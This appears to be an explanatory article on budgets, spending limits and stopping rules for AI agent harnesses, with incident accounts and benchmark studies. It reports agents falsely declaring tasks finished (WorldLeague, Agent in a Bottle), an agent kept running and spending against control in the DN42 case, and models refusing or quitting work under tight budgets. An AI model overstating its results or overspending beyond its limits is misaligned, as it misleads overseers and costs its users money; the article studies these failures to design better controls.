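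The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian, who only wrote about the incident, for the operator, so the account of the duplicates deserves some caution. The agent kept running while DN42 members fed it misleading advice and endless text, which Cross describes as resisting shutdown. But those members could not shut it down, and it stopped when the operator shut it down.

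A token budget in the harness would have missed nearly all of this spending, since AWS charged for the servers separately. A limit based on the AWS bill would have reacted too late, because the agent spent the money within a day. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing runs roughly a day behind what agents spend.

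The operator could have restricted the AWS account to one or two small servers. AWS would then have refused the first oversized request, whatever the agent's reasons. Requiring a person's approval for any purchase above a set price, as Cross recommends, would also have worked.

The key's expiry was a poor substitute for either control. At the average rate of $272 an hour, a full week would have cost about $45,700. An expired key also blocks only new requests, so servers that are already running keep costing money until someone shuts them down. The same happens when a harness stops the agent without closing what the agent has rented.

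### A wallet that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for coding sessions with Claude from a prepaid wallet. Whenever the wallet ran out, it charged his card another $1,000 and the work continued. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jenkins says he checked a usage dashboard and found that one weekend's coding had cost $1,000.

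Churchill, in *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), writes that nobody was watching the agent. But according to Lichtenberg, Jenkins was working on the project by phone during the dinner. Jenkins blames the waste partly on the agent's mistakes and partly on approving one suggestion after another until the project had gone in an unwanted direction. Jenkins was therefore approving the work but not keeping track of the total spending.

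Many of Maxio's employees have spending limits and must ask for approval to exceed them. Jenkins had no such limit, though one would have worked. Turning off the wallet's refill would also have been enough, since the agent stops when its wallet is empty.

Jenkins has since moved simple tasks to cheaper models and installed tools that shorten the agent's replies. Jenkins estimates that one of these tools cuts token use by 70%. If so, each $1,000 would last a little over three times as long, but there would still be no limit on how often the wallet refills.

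### Alerts, hard limits and refills

An *alert* sends a message when spending reaches a set amount, but the work continues. A *hard limit* blocks further paid requests. An *automatic refill* buys more credit so that requests can continue. The three settings are easy to confuse because each includes an amount of money, but they lead to very different bills.

The accounting agent spent about $833 a minute on average. This table shows what each control would have done at that rate if set at $50.

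| Control | What happens at $50 | Approximate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A person gets a message and stops the agent ten minutes later | $8,400 |
| Hard limit | No new calls start | $50, plus any calls already under way |
| Automatic refill | The card pays another $50, and does so again each time | $50,000 after an hour, in about 1,000 charges |

Alerts are more useful when an agent spends slowly. At its average rate, the DN42 agent spent $50 in about 11 minutes, so an immediate alert could have prevented most of the bill, but one based on day-old billing data would have come too late.

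A setting called a "budget" or "cap" may not stop spending. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant, Jesse Davies, whose account had a budget of 10 Australian dollars. An attacker used a key from a forgotten project to send more than 60,000 requests overnight, and the bill reached 25,672.86 Australian dollars, far above even a spending cap of about US$1,400. No runaway agent was involved, but an agent with the same key could have spent as much. The only safe way to find out whether a setting is a hard limit is to set it very low and try to exceed it.

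Anthropic's monthly spending cap is a hard limit, but it applies to a customer's whole account. One runaway agent could use up the month's budget and cut off every other agent on the account, so each run also needs a much lower limit.

Docker combines such a limit for each session with a kind of alert. The display turns amber as spending approaches the limit and red just before it, and the program stops the run when spending reaches the limit. The closing message names the setting that someone would have to raise. Developers can also create named budgets for particular kinds of work, such as 3 cents for running commands. An agent may draw on several budgets at once, and the first to run out stops the run.

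By default, Docker sets no budget for a run, and any budget someone declares resets with each new session. An unattended job spread over many sessions therefore has no overall ceiling.

### How spending passes a hard limit

Docker's manual shows a run that stopped after spending $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300. The program checks spending only between steps, so the last step could begin while the total was under the limit, and its cost took the total 4% over. Docker advises developers to set the limit a little below the amount they can't afford to exceed.

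The excess can be far larger than 4%. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports two tests by Orbyt Labs with a one-cent ceiling. The runs stopped only after estimated spending reached $0.478471 and $0.4000276, or about 48 and 40 times the limit. These were estimates of usage under a subscription, so Orbyt was not billed those amounts. Both runs went over by less than 50 cents, which would hardly matter with a $50 ceiling. The overshoot depends on the cost of the calls under way, not the size of the limit, so very low limits produce the highest ratios.

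Parallel agents make the overshoot larger. Suppose the ceiling is B, up to k calls can run at once, and no call can cost more than c. The harness starts a call whenever the recorded total is below B. When it starts the last call, the recorded total is still below B, but up to k calls, including the new one, have not yet been added. Each of them can cost up to c, so

total spending < B + k × c

The harness can calculate c from the largest request it allows and the longest reply. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and a call is limited to 200,000 tokens in and 32,000 out, the input costs up to $1.00 and the output up to $0.80. If the provider charges 25% more for writing the input to its cache, the most expensive call costs $2.05. Ten agents working in parallel under a $50 ceiling could then spend almost $70.50.

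This calculation requires a cap on the length of each reply and an accurate count of calls, including any retries that a code library makes on its own. The cap on reply length is separate from the run's budget, but Docker calls both "max_tokens", so a developer who sets one may believe that the other is in place.

The accounting agent probably had many calls running at once, because it made more than four a second, which is faster than a large model usually answers. If each call took ten seconds, about 42 were running at any moment. A harness that counted only completed calls would have recorded $50 after 15 calls, but by then the agent would have started 57, at a total cost of about $190. That is nearly four times the ceiling, though still less than half a per cent of the real bill.

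### Reserving money before each call

A harness can prevent the overshoot by setting aside the most a call could cost before it starts the call, much as a hotel holds a deposit on a guest's card. It keeps two totals, the money spent (S) and the money on hold (H). For a call that could cost up to m:

1. The harness checks whether S + H + m is within the ceiling B.
2. If so, it adds m to H and starts the call. If not, the call waits or the run ends.
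3. When the call finishes, the harness takes m out of H and adds the real cost to S.

The first two steps must happen as a single operation. Otherwise, two agents could both find the last $2.05 available and each start a call. Because the real cost is never more than m, S + H never exceeds B, and neither does the final bill.

Suppose a run with a $50 ceiling has spent $45, and three agents are each about to make a call that could cost $2.05. The first two calls put $4.10 on hold. The third would bring the total to $51.15, so it has to wait. If the first two turn out to cost 30 cents each, spending is $45.60 with nothing on hold, and the third call can start.

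In this example, the harness holds $4.10 to pay for 60 cents of work. Near the ceiling, agents therefore wait for money that is held for other agents and will probably not be used, and the run may end with up to $2.05 unspent. Measuring each request before sending it reduces the waste, because the harness can hold less for a short request than for the longest possible one.

Bartak writes that Orbyt's test protocol had wrongly described its control as a reservation, when the records showed that it stopped a run only after the run had passed its limit. A real reservation would have kept each run from spending more than a cent, because the harness would have refused any call that might cost more than that, possibly including the first.

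The guarantee holds only if the harness has the price and makes every purchase itself. If Docker's program has no price for a model, developers can enter one. If a connection drops before the provider reports the cost, the harness should keep the money on hold until the actual cost is available.

Reservations for servers also need an end time. A server that costs $2 an hour has no maximum cost unless something is certain to shut it down. If it shuts down automatically after ten hours, the harness can reserve $20 for it. The shutdown must not depend on the agent, which may have crashed or run out of money by then.

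### Detecting repeated calls

A spending limit still lets a stuck agent use up its whole allowance. Churchill objects that a fixed limit cannot distinguish "a thousand dollars of progress from a thousand dollars of going in circles". Many harnesses therefore also check for repetition.

A simple detector turns the name and details of each tool call into a short code and compares it with the codes of recent calls. If the same code appears, say, five times in a row, the harness warns the model or ends the run. This takes almost no compute and doesn't require judging the work.

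It would probably have caught the DN42 agent if the agent really sent the same template each time. But a new name or timestamp in each deployment would have changed the code and hidden the repetition. Five deployments are also a lot when each one rents more servers, so the threshold needs to be lower for expensive actions.

The accounting agent would have been harder to catch, because if it tried a different correction each time, no two calls were identical. Counting errors might have worked better, since an agent that gets the same error from the same tool twenty times is probably stuck, even if its requests vary. Neither method would have helped in Jenkins's case, because the conversation kept moving and the calls presumably succeeded while the project went in the wrong direction.

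A detector that checks only for consecutive repeats also misses an agent that alternates between two calls, such as reading a file and undoing an edit. Comparing each call with the last twenty or so would catch this. Repetition can also be missed when agents work in parallel, since ten agents can each make the same call four times without any of them reaching five.

Checks for repeated calls also raise false alarms. A coding agent runs the same test command after every edit, and an agent waiting for a long job may check its status every minute. The harness can avoid flagging the tests by comparing results as well as calls, because the test output usually changes as the code improves. This doesn't work for the status checks, which correctly return "still running" each time. For those, a tool that waits for the job and returns a single result works better than a higher threshold.

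Churchill's company, Workloft, has a panel of other models sample each running job and judge whether it is getting closer to completion. This could catch an agent that varies its mistakes, but the panel costs money and can mistake a productive job for a stuck one, or the reverse. Churchill gives no error rates. Progress can be hard to judge. In the Zenith team's Git task, for example, scores stayed flat for several rounds and then jumped.

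### Choosing where to stop

A $50 ceiling would have saved the financial company nearly all the money its agent spent. But it would have cut short the $200 run that produced a playable game and ended Rajasekaran's run for a music program during the first build, which alone cost $71.08. A company that uses one ceiling for every task will either cut off its large projects or leave its small ones almost unprotected.

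When a run reaches its ceiling, the money already spent is gone, so only the next amount matters. If finishing the work is worth V, another x dollars would finish it with probability p, and further harm would cost D on average, then continuing makes sense if

p × V > x + D

If a repair is worth $400 and the agent can do no damage, spending another $50 is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 12.5%. If the agent can change a billing database, the damage it might do may cost much more than the $50, and even a good chance of success may not justify continuing.

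The difficulty is estimating p. Because costs vary so much between runs of the same task, a ceiling close to the average would stop many normal runs. Past runs of similar tasks are a better guide than the agent's own forecast, which Bai and colleagues found unreliable. If nearly all successful runs cost less than $8, a ceiling of $20 leaves room for an unusually hard case and still stops a runaway early.

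Stopping a useful run too early does less harm than letting a runaway continue, provided the harness saves the work first. A person can then raise the limit and resume the run, which is delayed and uses some tokens to reread the notes. The loss from a runaway grows until something else ends it. This favours a fairly low ceiling for unattended runs that can be resumed.

A pause for approval is a compromise, and Maxio uses one for its staff. The pause works during office hours, but overnight it has the same effect as a stop. People may also approve more spending out of habit, as Jenkins did with the agent's suggestions. Docker's program offers to continue when a run reaches its step limit, but not when it reaches its budget. To continue past the budget, the user has to edit the configuration file, which takes more thought than pressing a button.

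Stopping an agent exactly at its ceiling can cause a different loss, because it may have no money left to undo a half-made change or close the servers it has rented. The harness can reserve part of the budget for this, as Bounded Loops reserves part of its time limit for a handover note. With a ceiling of $50 and a reserve of $3, ordinary work would end at $47, and the harness would then allow only clean-up actions.

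## Telling the agent how much budget is left

A spending limit works whether or not the agent knows about it. A model has no built-in way to track its spending, so unless the harness adds the remaining budget to the record, the agent may not know whether it has used a tenth of its budget or nearly all of it. Showing the agent this figure might help it plan or lead it to give up sooner on a hopeless task, but it might also make it rush its answer.

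### A countdown in tenths

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, compared two harnesses built at Meta. In both, a controller assigns work to workers, and every model call by either one counts toward a single budget. The simpler harness, Direct Control, chooses each action in one call with the whole history in view. Its instructions state the total budget, and the harness then does the following:

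1. After each tenth of the budget, it adds a line with the number of calls used and the number remaining.
2. After nine tenths, it adds a message beginning "FINISH NOW", which tells the agent to submit its best answer on that turn.
3. If the budget runs out first, it submits the latest worker's output.

The "FINISH NOW" message warns that the latest output may not be the one the agent would have chosen. This matters because the latest version is not always the best. With Rajasekaran's web pages, a middle version was often better. On coding tasks, the harness submits the shared folder as it stands, so the instructions require the agent to keep the code working throughout.

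In the other harness, the Meta-Reasoning Agent, the controller makes each decision in four stages. It assesses the work so far, proposes next actions, evaluates them and dispatches workers. The harness includes the budget only in the evaluation stage, so that the controller can still propose actions that would use a lot of it.

The table shows average scores for three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

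| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget in calls | Direct Control | Meta-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 30 mathematical proofs | 100 | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 visual puzzles | 100 | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| LongCoT-mini | 507 long reasoning problems | 100 | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs to rebuild | 1,200 | 58.6% | 62.5% |

These results don't show whether the budget messages helped, because every system in the study received budget information. Dahal and colleagues added it to Claude Code and Codex for the comparison. The two harnesses also had the same number of calls, but individual calls can differ greatly in cost.

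The study does show that an agent may ignore a large remaining budget. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, Direct Control used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. A run that stopped there would have received one update, showing about 90% of the budget left, and would never have reached the "FINISH NOW" message. Direct Control's score stayed near 64% whether the budget was 400 or 1,200 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent's rose from 64.1% to 71.5%.

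Using more of the budget did not guarantee better work either. With Opus 4.8, Direct Control doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as the budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. At the smallest budget, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6%, lower than Direct Control, probably because each round of decisions takes at least four calls before any worker starts.

### Planning with a visible budget

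*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares web search agents with and without a visible budget. Its Budget Tracker starts with a short guide to tool use at different budget levels. After each tool result, it adds how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many are left. With a limit of 100 uses per tool, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for each of the three models on each of the three sets of questions.

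They also compared different ceilings, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions.

| Agent | Ceiling per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |

With a ceiling of ten in both cases, the tracker increased the cost by 31%, mainly because the agent did more. The cost per correct answer hardly changed, at about 53 cents with the tracker and 50 cents without it. The 31% cost reduction that Liu and colleagues report comes from comparing the second row with the third, where the ceiling is ten times higher.

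Without the tracker, agents allowed 100 searches used about 14 on average. They stopped after concluding that their answer was good enough or that they were stuck. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger system, BATS, which plans its searches and checks its answers based on the remaining budget. It scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for the basic agent and 14.6% for the agent with the tracker. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its own check scored 18.7%, and removing both the planning and the checks lowered that to 14.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from planning, checking and making further attempts, and much less came from showing the agent its remaining budget.

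### Comparing the message with an unrelated sentence

Any extra sentence in the instructions can change what a model does, regardless of its content. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a placebo, a sentence of similar length that described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. The agents repaired short Python programs under a cap that allowed about two attempts. Each row of the table covers 544 runs on the same 136 tasks.

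| Added sentence | Cap enforced | Tasks solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The budget sentence raised the success rate under the cap by 4.4 points, which would have looked like a benefit if the placebo sentence hadn't raised it by 7.2. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8-point difference ran from 6.2 points in the placebo's favour to 0.7 points in the budget sentence's favour. Under a tighter cap, the budget sentence did 4.2 points worse than the placebo. The agent solved 58.0% of tasks with a countdown on every turn and 58.7% with a neutral line.

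The cap itself had a far larger effect, cutting the success rate by 20 percentage points and the tokens per solved task by more than 90%. A quarter of the uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must account for most of the tokens the cap saved.

Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, and their gains of 1.0 to 2.6 points are smaller than the effect of the unrelated sentence in Nabi and colleagues' experiment. Some or all of the tracker's benefit could therefore come from adding text rather than from the budget information in it. But Nabi and colleagues used small open models on short tasks, and an agent with two attempts has little to plan. They also tested only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may itself have changed the models' behaviour. A similar experiment with stronger models on long tasks would be more informative.

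A countdown can help a lot when the agent has an obvious way to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they saw the remaining time on every turn. The agents with the countdown accepted offers more often, although the offers were no better.

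The same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was on the number of turns instead of the time. It could count turns from the conversation but had no clock. Repeating the original time limit on every turn did not reliably produce the same benefit, and words that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than a number. The results varied between models. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, notes that agents given timestamps still fail.

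### Giving up on a hopeless task

A countdown shows an agent how much budget is left, but not whether using it would help. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When asked, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, yet it then answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

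Zhang and colleagues then gave four open models a budget of eight actions with a counter, and told them that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Success rose by 4 to 12 points compared with a prompt that only permitted answers from memory. But on questions where a tool was failing, the smaller models gave most of their answers on the last action. When the budget doubled to sixteen actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls, with no more success. With the counter and warning, these models answered before the budget ran out but did not stop early when the search was hopeless.

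Under one rule, the harness removed every option except giving an answer once the agent had judged five results in a row useless. With this rule, the stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled, and Haiku's overall success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. When Zhang and colleagues put the same rule in the instructions instead, the models followed it partly or not at all.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness could use the agent's own forecast in a similar way. They replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at each step how much more budget the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. The models were too optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget was used up, and that rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

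Ending a run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because it would have ended some runs that went on to succeed. GPT-5.2 Instant's verdicts would have saved the largest share of tokens but had the highest rate of false alarms, at 6.6%. These figures don't count the tokens used to ask for a verdict at every step, and nobody used the verdicts to stop a live run. A harness could reduce false alarms by waiting for two such verdicts in a row, but it would then stop runs later.

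### Hurried and overstated answers

Pressure to finish can also make the result worse. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a paper on deadlines, cites work by Wu and colleagues in which reasoning models under time pressure could stop reasoning early and answer incorrectly. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a manual page for a feature that shows Claude a running countdown of tokens, says that if the budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, attempt a much smaller version, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's engineers saw similar early wrapping-up near the context limit. An agent short of budget may also take risks, a possibility relevant to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

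Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, and to start testing with a budget large enough for 99% of those tasks. If Claude starts refusing work after a developer sets a budget, the first thing to try is a larger one.

Agents also overstate their success when they have plenty of budget left. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test of agents on physical tasks, agents declared the task finished in 279 runs. Only 41 had fully succeeded, and 196 earned no credit. Two of the models had typically used 15% to 19% of their budget when they wrongly declared a task finished. Lack of budget can't explain these errors, so a larger budget would probably not prevent them.

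*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an extreme case. The task was to process millions of items, but a tool showed the agent only the first 49 lines of the file. The agent concluded that there were 49 items, delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. A gate that compared the number of answers with the number of items would have rejected the work.

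### Why a countdown cannot enforce a limit

A countdown is text in the model's input, and the model can misjudge or ignore it like any other instruction. In the *Agent in a Bottle* experiments, the agents knew their budget, but the harness still stopped many runs for using it up. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same stated budget but no enforced stop, some results improved substantially, so those agents had failed to fit their work into the budget they could see. A countdown also cannot stop a command that hangs, because the model cannot act on a message until the command returns.

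Anthropic describes its task budget, which covers the whole job, as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and notes that Claude may exceed it to avoid interrupting an action midway. The enforced limit on output, max_tokens, applies to each request separately, so neither setting can cap the total for the job.

Unlike the bill, the countdown counts each piece of text only once, so the 100-step run in the earlier example would use about 200,000 tokens of a task budget while sending 10.4 million tokens. If the harness compacts the conversation, it must pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown will restart from the full budget.

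The harness therefore needs to track usage and stop the run itself, whatever budget it shows the agent. It can also show a smaller budget than the one it enforces, so that an agent that tries to stay within the budget it sees has room to finish an action or write a handover note.

The harness also needs a rule for what happens when the agent reaches the real limit. Dahal and colleagues force a submission. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, instead demonstrates a pause, using a spending cap that Anthropic's hosted service enforces between model requests. An agent researching a market report had a cap of 10 cents and stopped at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before writing anything, so a forced submission would have contained no report. The pause kept the agent's files and conversation, and after Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. Forcing an answer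 makes sense for a benchmark that needs a score for every task, but a pause wastes less in ordinary work that someone can resume.

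## How benchmarks count runs, timeouts and crashes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and its main score is usually the percentage of runs that pass. But some runs end without an answer to grade, because the agent reaches a limit or a server breaks down. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or repeat it. The same agent can get quite different scores depending on which they choose.

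### Three scores from the same 100 runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 60 and fails 22. Another 10 runs reach the time limit, and 8 crash because of a fault in the evaluator's servers.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 60 / 100 | 60.0% |
| Leave out the crashes | 60 / 92 | 65.2% |
| Leave out the crashes and the timeouts | 60 / 82 | 73.2% |

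Leaving out the crashes is reasonable if the fault could have hit any task. Rerunning the eight crashed tasks should then give about the same score. If the agent passes 65.2% of them, it gains about five passes, for a total of 65 out of 100.

Leaving out the timeouts is much harder to justify. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the remaining 82 are probably easier than the full set. Under this rule, an agent that timed out on every task it couldn't solve would score 100%. Timeouts aren't always the agent's fault, though, since a slow model provider can also cause them.

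### Four sets of rules from 2026

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants improve by remembering earlier sessions, and *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when their helpers report back mid-task. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), agents do made-up office tasks while the evaluators vary one source of difficulty, such as the number of available tools. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), agents write programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate.

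| Evaluation | Limits on one run | If a run reaches a limit | If a run crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | 300 seconds for most agents | Zero for a timeout | Zero, with no rerun |
| Async-RBench | 100 replies from the main agent; 2,400 seconds | Normal grading | Rerun if the infrastructure was at fault |
| ToolBottleneckBench | 128,000 tokens; 1,024 tokens per reply; two tool calls more than the task needs | Failure | Failure |
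| Finite-element study | 2 million tokens; two hours; 200 iterations | Failure if there is no submission | Failure if there is no submission |

On the 100 runs above, Async-RBench's rules would give about 65%, and the other three sets of rules would give 60%.

Scoring every crash as zero is simple and leaves no room for favouritism, but it can penalise an agent for a failure it didn't cause. The agents in PAST-Bench have their own rules for retrying failed model requests. For example, nanobot retries three times, while the benchmark adds no retries for ZeroClaw. A brief outage could therefore give ZeroClaw a zero but leave nanobot's score unchanged.

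A slow model provider can also lower scores. PAST-Bench runs with the model Kimi K2.6 took 258 seconds on average, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the provider's delays. The limit was 300 seconds, so with a slightly slower provider, some passing runs might have timed out and scored zero. Xue and colleagues gave one agent, Agent-Zero, 1,200 seconds because too many of its runs timed out at 300, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. These problems affect the benchmark's main result less, because it compares each agent with and without its memories under the same limits.

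The rarer crashes are, the less the rule for counting them matters. Xu and colleagues count infrastructure faults as failures, but these affected just 9 of their 26,576 scored cases.

Reruns are fairer to the agent, but the evaluator has to decide which runs qualify. An evaluator who looks for server faults only among failed runs will turn a few failures into passes and never rerun a lucky pass. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't accept a low score as a reason for a rerun. Each rerun uses the same task and settings and replaces the crashed run, so the total number of runs stays the same. They also never pick the best of several valid runs. In a manual check of 405 runs, human reviewers agreed with the automatic graders on 96.6% of items, and infrastructure failures caused every disagreement. Some faults had affected the scores without being noticed, so Zeng and colleagues fixed them and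 reran the affected runs.

### When a run is over

In Async-RBench, a run ends the first time the main agent calls the "finish" tool, even if its helpers are still working, so an agent can fail a task by stopping too early. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a helper still had a set of plans to return. The harness cancelled the helper, so the plans never arrived and the run failed.

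Zeng and colleagues record why a run ended separately from its score, so they can tell an early finish from a timeout. But their score for handling a helper's report is zero both when an agent handles the report badly and when it finishes before the report arrives.

ToolBottleneckBench ends a run early if success has become impossible. For each task, a program has proved the minimum number of tool calls needed, and the agent may make two more than that. If a task needs six calls, the agent gets eight, and the harness stops the run after three wasted calls because only five remain. This *infeasibility stop* saves tokens without changing the score. But it requires a known minimum, which isn't available in ordinary work or in benchmarks with unsolvable tasks, such as ExploitGym.

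The reason a run ended can also correct a wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues check each run against nine requirements in order and record the first one it misses. In 849 failed runs, the first missed requirement was selecting the right tools, but the agents in those runs had made no tool calls at all. In 838 of them, the harness had cut off the model's reply at 1,024 tokens. Of all 3,725 failures they graded this way, 91.5% ended at a limit or an infeasibility stop, and 5.5% ended with a wrong conclusion.

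### At least one success, or success every time

Agents vary from run to run, so many evaluators try each task several times. They can then report how often at least one try succeeds or how often all of them do. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then

at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k tries = p^k

Researchers call the first measure Pass@k and the second Pass^k. With p = 0.6 and three tries, Pass@3 is 93.6% and Pass^3 is 21.6%.

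Evaluators can't calculate Pass@3 or Pass^3 from an overall score of 60% alone. If an agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, its average, Pass@3 and Pass^3 are all 60%, and retrying doesn't help. Evaluators therefore need to run each task several times.

Hamdi and colleagues ran each of their 17 tasks five times to estimate Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, and Pass^3, the chance that all three do. If three of the five runs succeed, there are ten ways to choose three runs. All ten include a success, because only two runs failed, but only one consists entirely of successes, so the estimates for that task are 100% for Pass@3 and 10% for Pass^3. Five runs give only a rough estimate for one task, so the researchers average the estimates over all 17. Claude Opus 5 in a simple harness scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass^3.

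A retry policy, such as a bounded loop, can give users correct results at the rate Pass@k measures, but only with a gate that recognises correct work. This table shows what a user receives when each try succeeds with probability p = 0.6, the policy allows up to three tries, and the gate approves all correct work.

| Gate | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the first result counts | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
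| Approves 20% of wrong work | 85.3% | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| Approves no wrong work | 93.6% | 0% | 6.4% |

A failed try must also do no lasting harm, such as paying out a refund that the next try pays again.

The finite-element study shows why an agent's own tests are a poor check on its code. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests covered too few cases, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. Adding a separate tester agent, which could run the program but not read its source code, raised the best scores to 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass^3. That setup used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had written more correct code than Opus 5 even without a harness, so the models may account for part of the gain.

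Pass^k is the better measure for someone who relies on an agent to do the same job repeatedly without checking the results. A good gate also improves pass^k. If retries raise the success rate of each job from 60% to 93.6%, the chance that three jobs in a row all succeed rises from 21.6% to 82%.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. These are tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. They rarely have a good gate to tell successes from failures, so the agent usually has to succeed on the first try. With a perfect gate, an agent that succeeds half the time could reach 98.4% in six tries.

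### How much limits change scores

Xu and colleagues directly tested the effect of a limit on reply length. With replies limited to 1,024 tokens, increasing the number of available tools from 8 to 128 lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some models used up all their tokens on reasoning before they had called any tool. For the six combinations of model and harness that reached the limit most often, the larger set of tools lowered the success rate by 43.7 points. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the drop for these combinations was only 2.7 points, so the lower limit had caused nearly all of the original drop.

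A limit may also explain Xu and colleagues' most dramatic result. Agents solved 85% of tasks that needed a chain of 14 calls, but none that needed 30. In 69 of the 80 runs, they exceeded their limit of 128,000 tokens, which is easy to do when every request resends the whole record. Xu and colleagues did not test a larger budget, so it is unknown whether the agents could have completed the 30-call tasks with more tokens.

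The same budget can also restrict one harness far more than another. In the finite-element study, 9 of 510 runs in the simple harness ended at a limit, compared with 83 of 510 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness. On one task, Kimi K3 wrote correct code in all five trials when it had to answer in a single reply, but in OpenHands it used up 2 million tokens in all five trials without submitting anything.

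In 2025, METR set a limit of 2 million tokens per task, intended to be high enough not to hold agents back. Newer models can benefit from much larger budgets. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reported that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

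Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce five, and ten at $10 produce six. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and about $16.70, respectively. The $5 budget is the most economical, but an evaluator measuring the agent's best performance would need the $10 budget.

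Higher limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first and hides much of what newer models can do.

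Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised scores on two software benchmarks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

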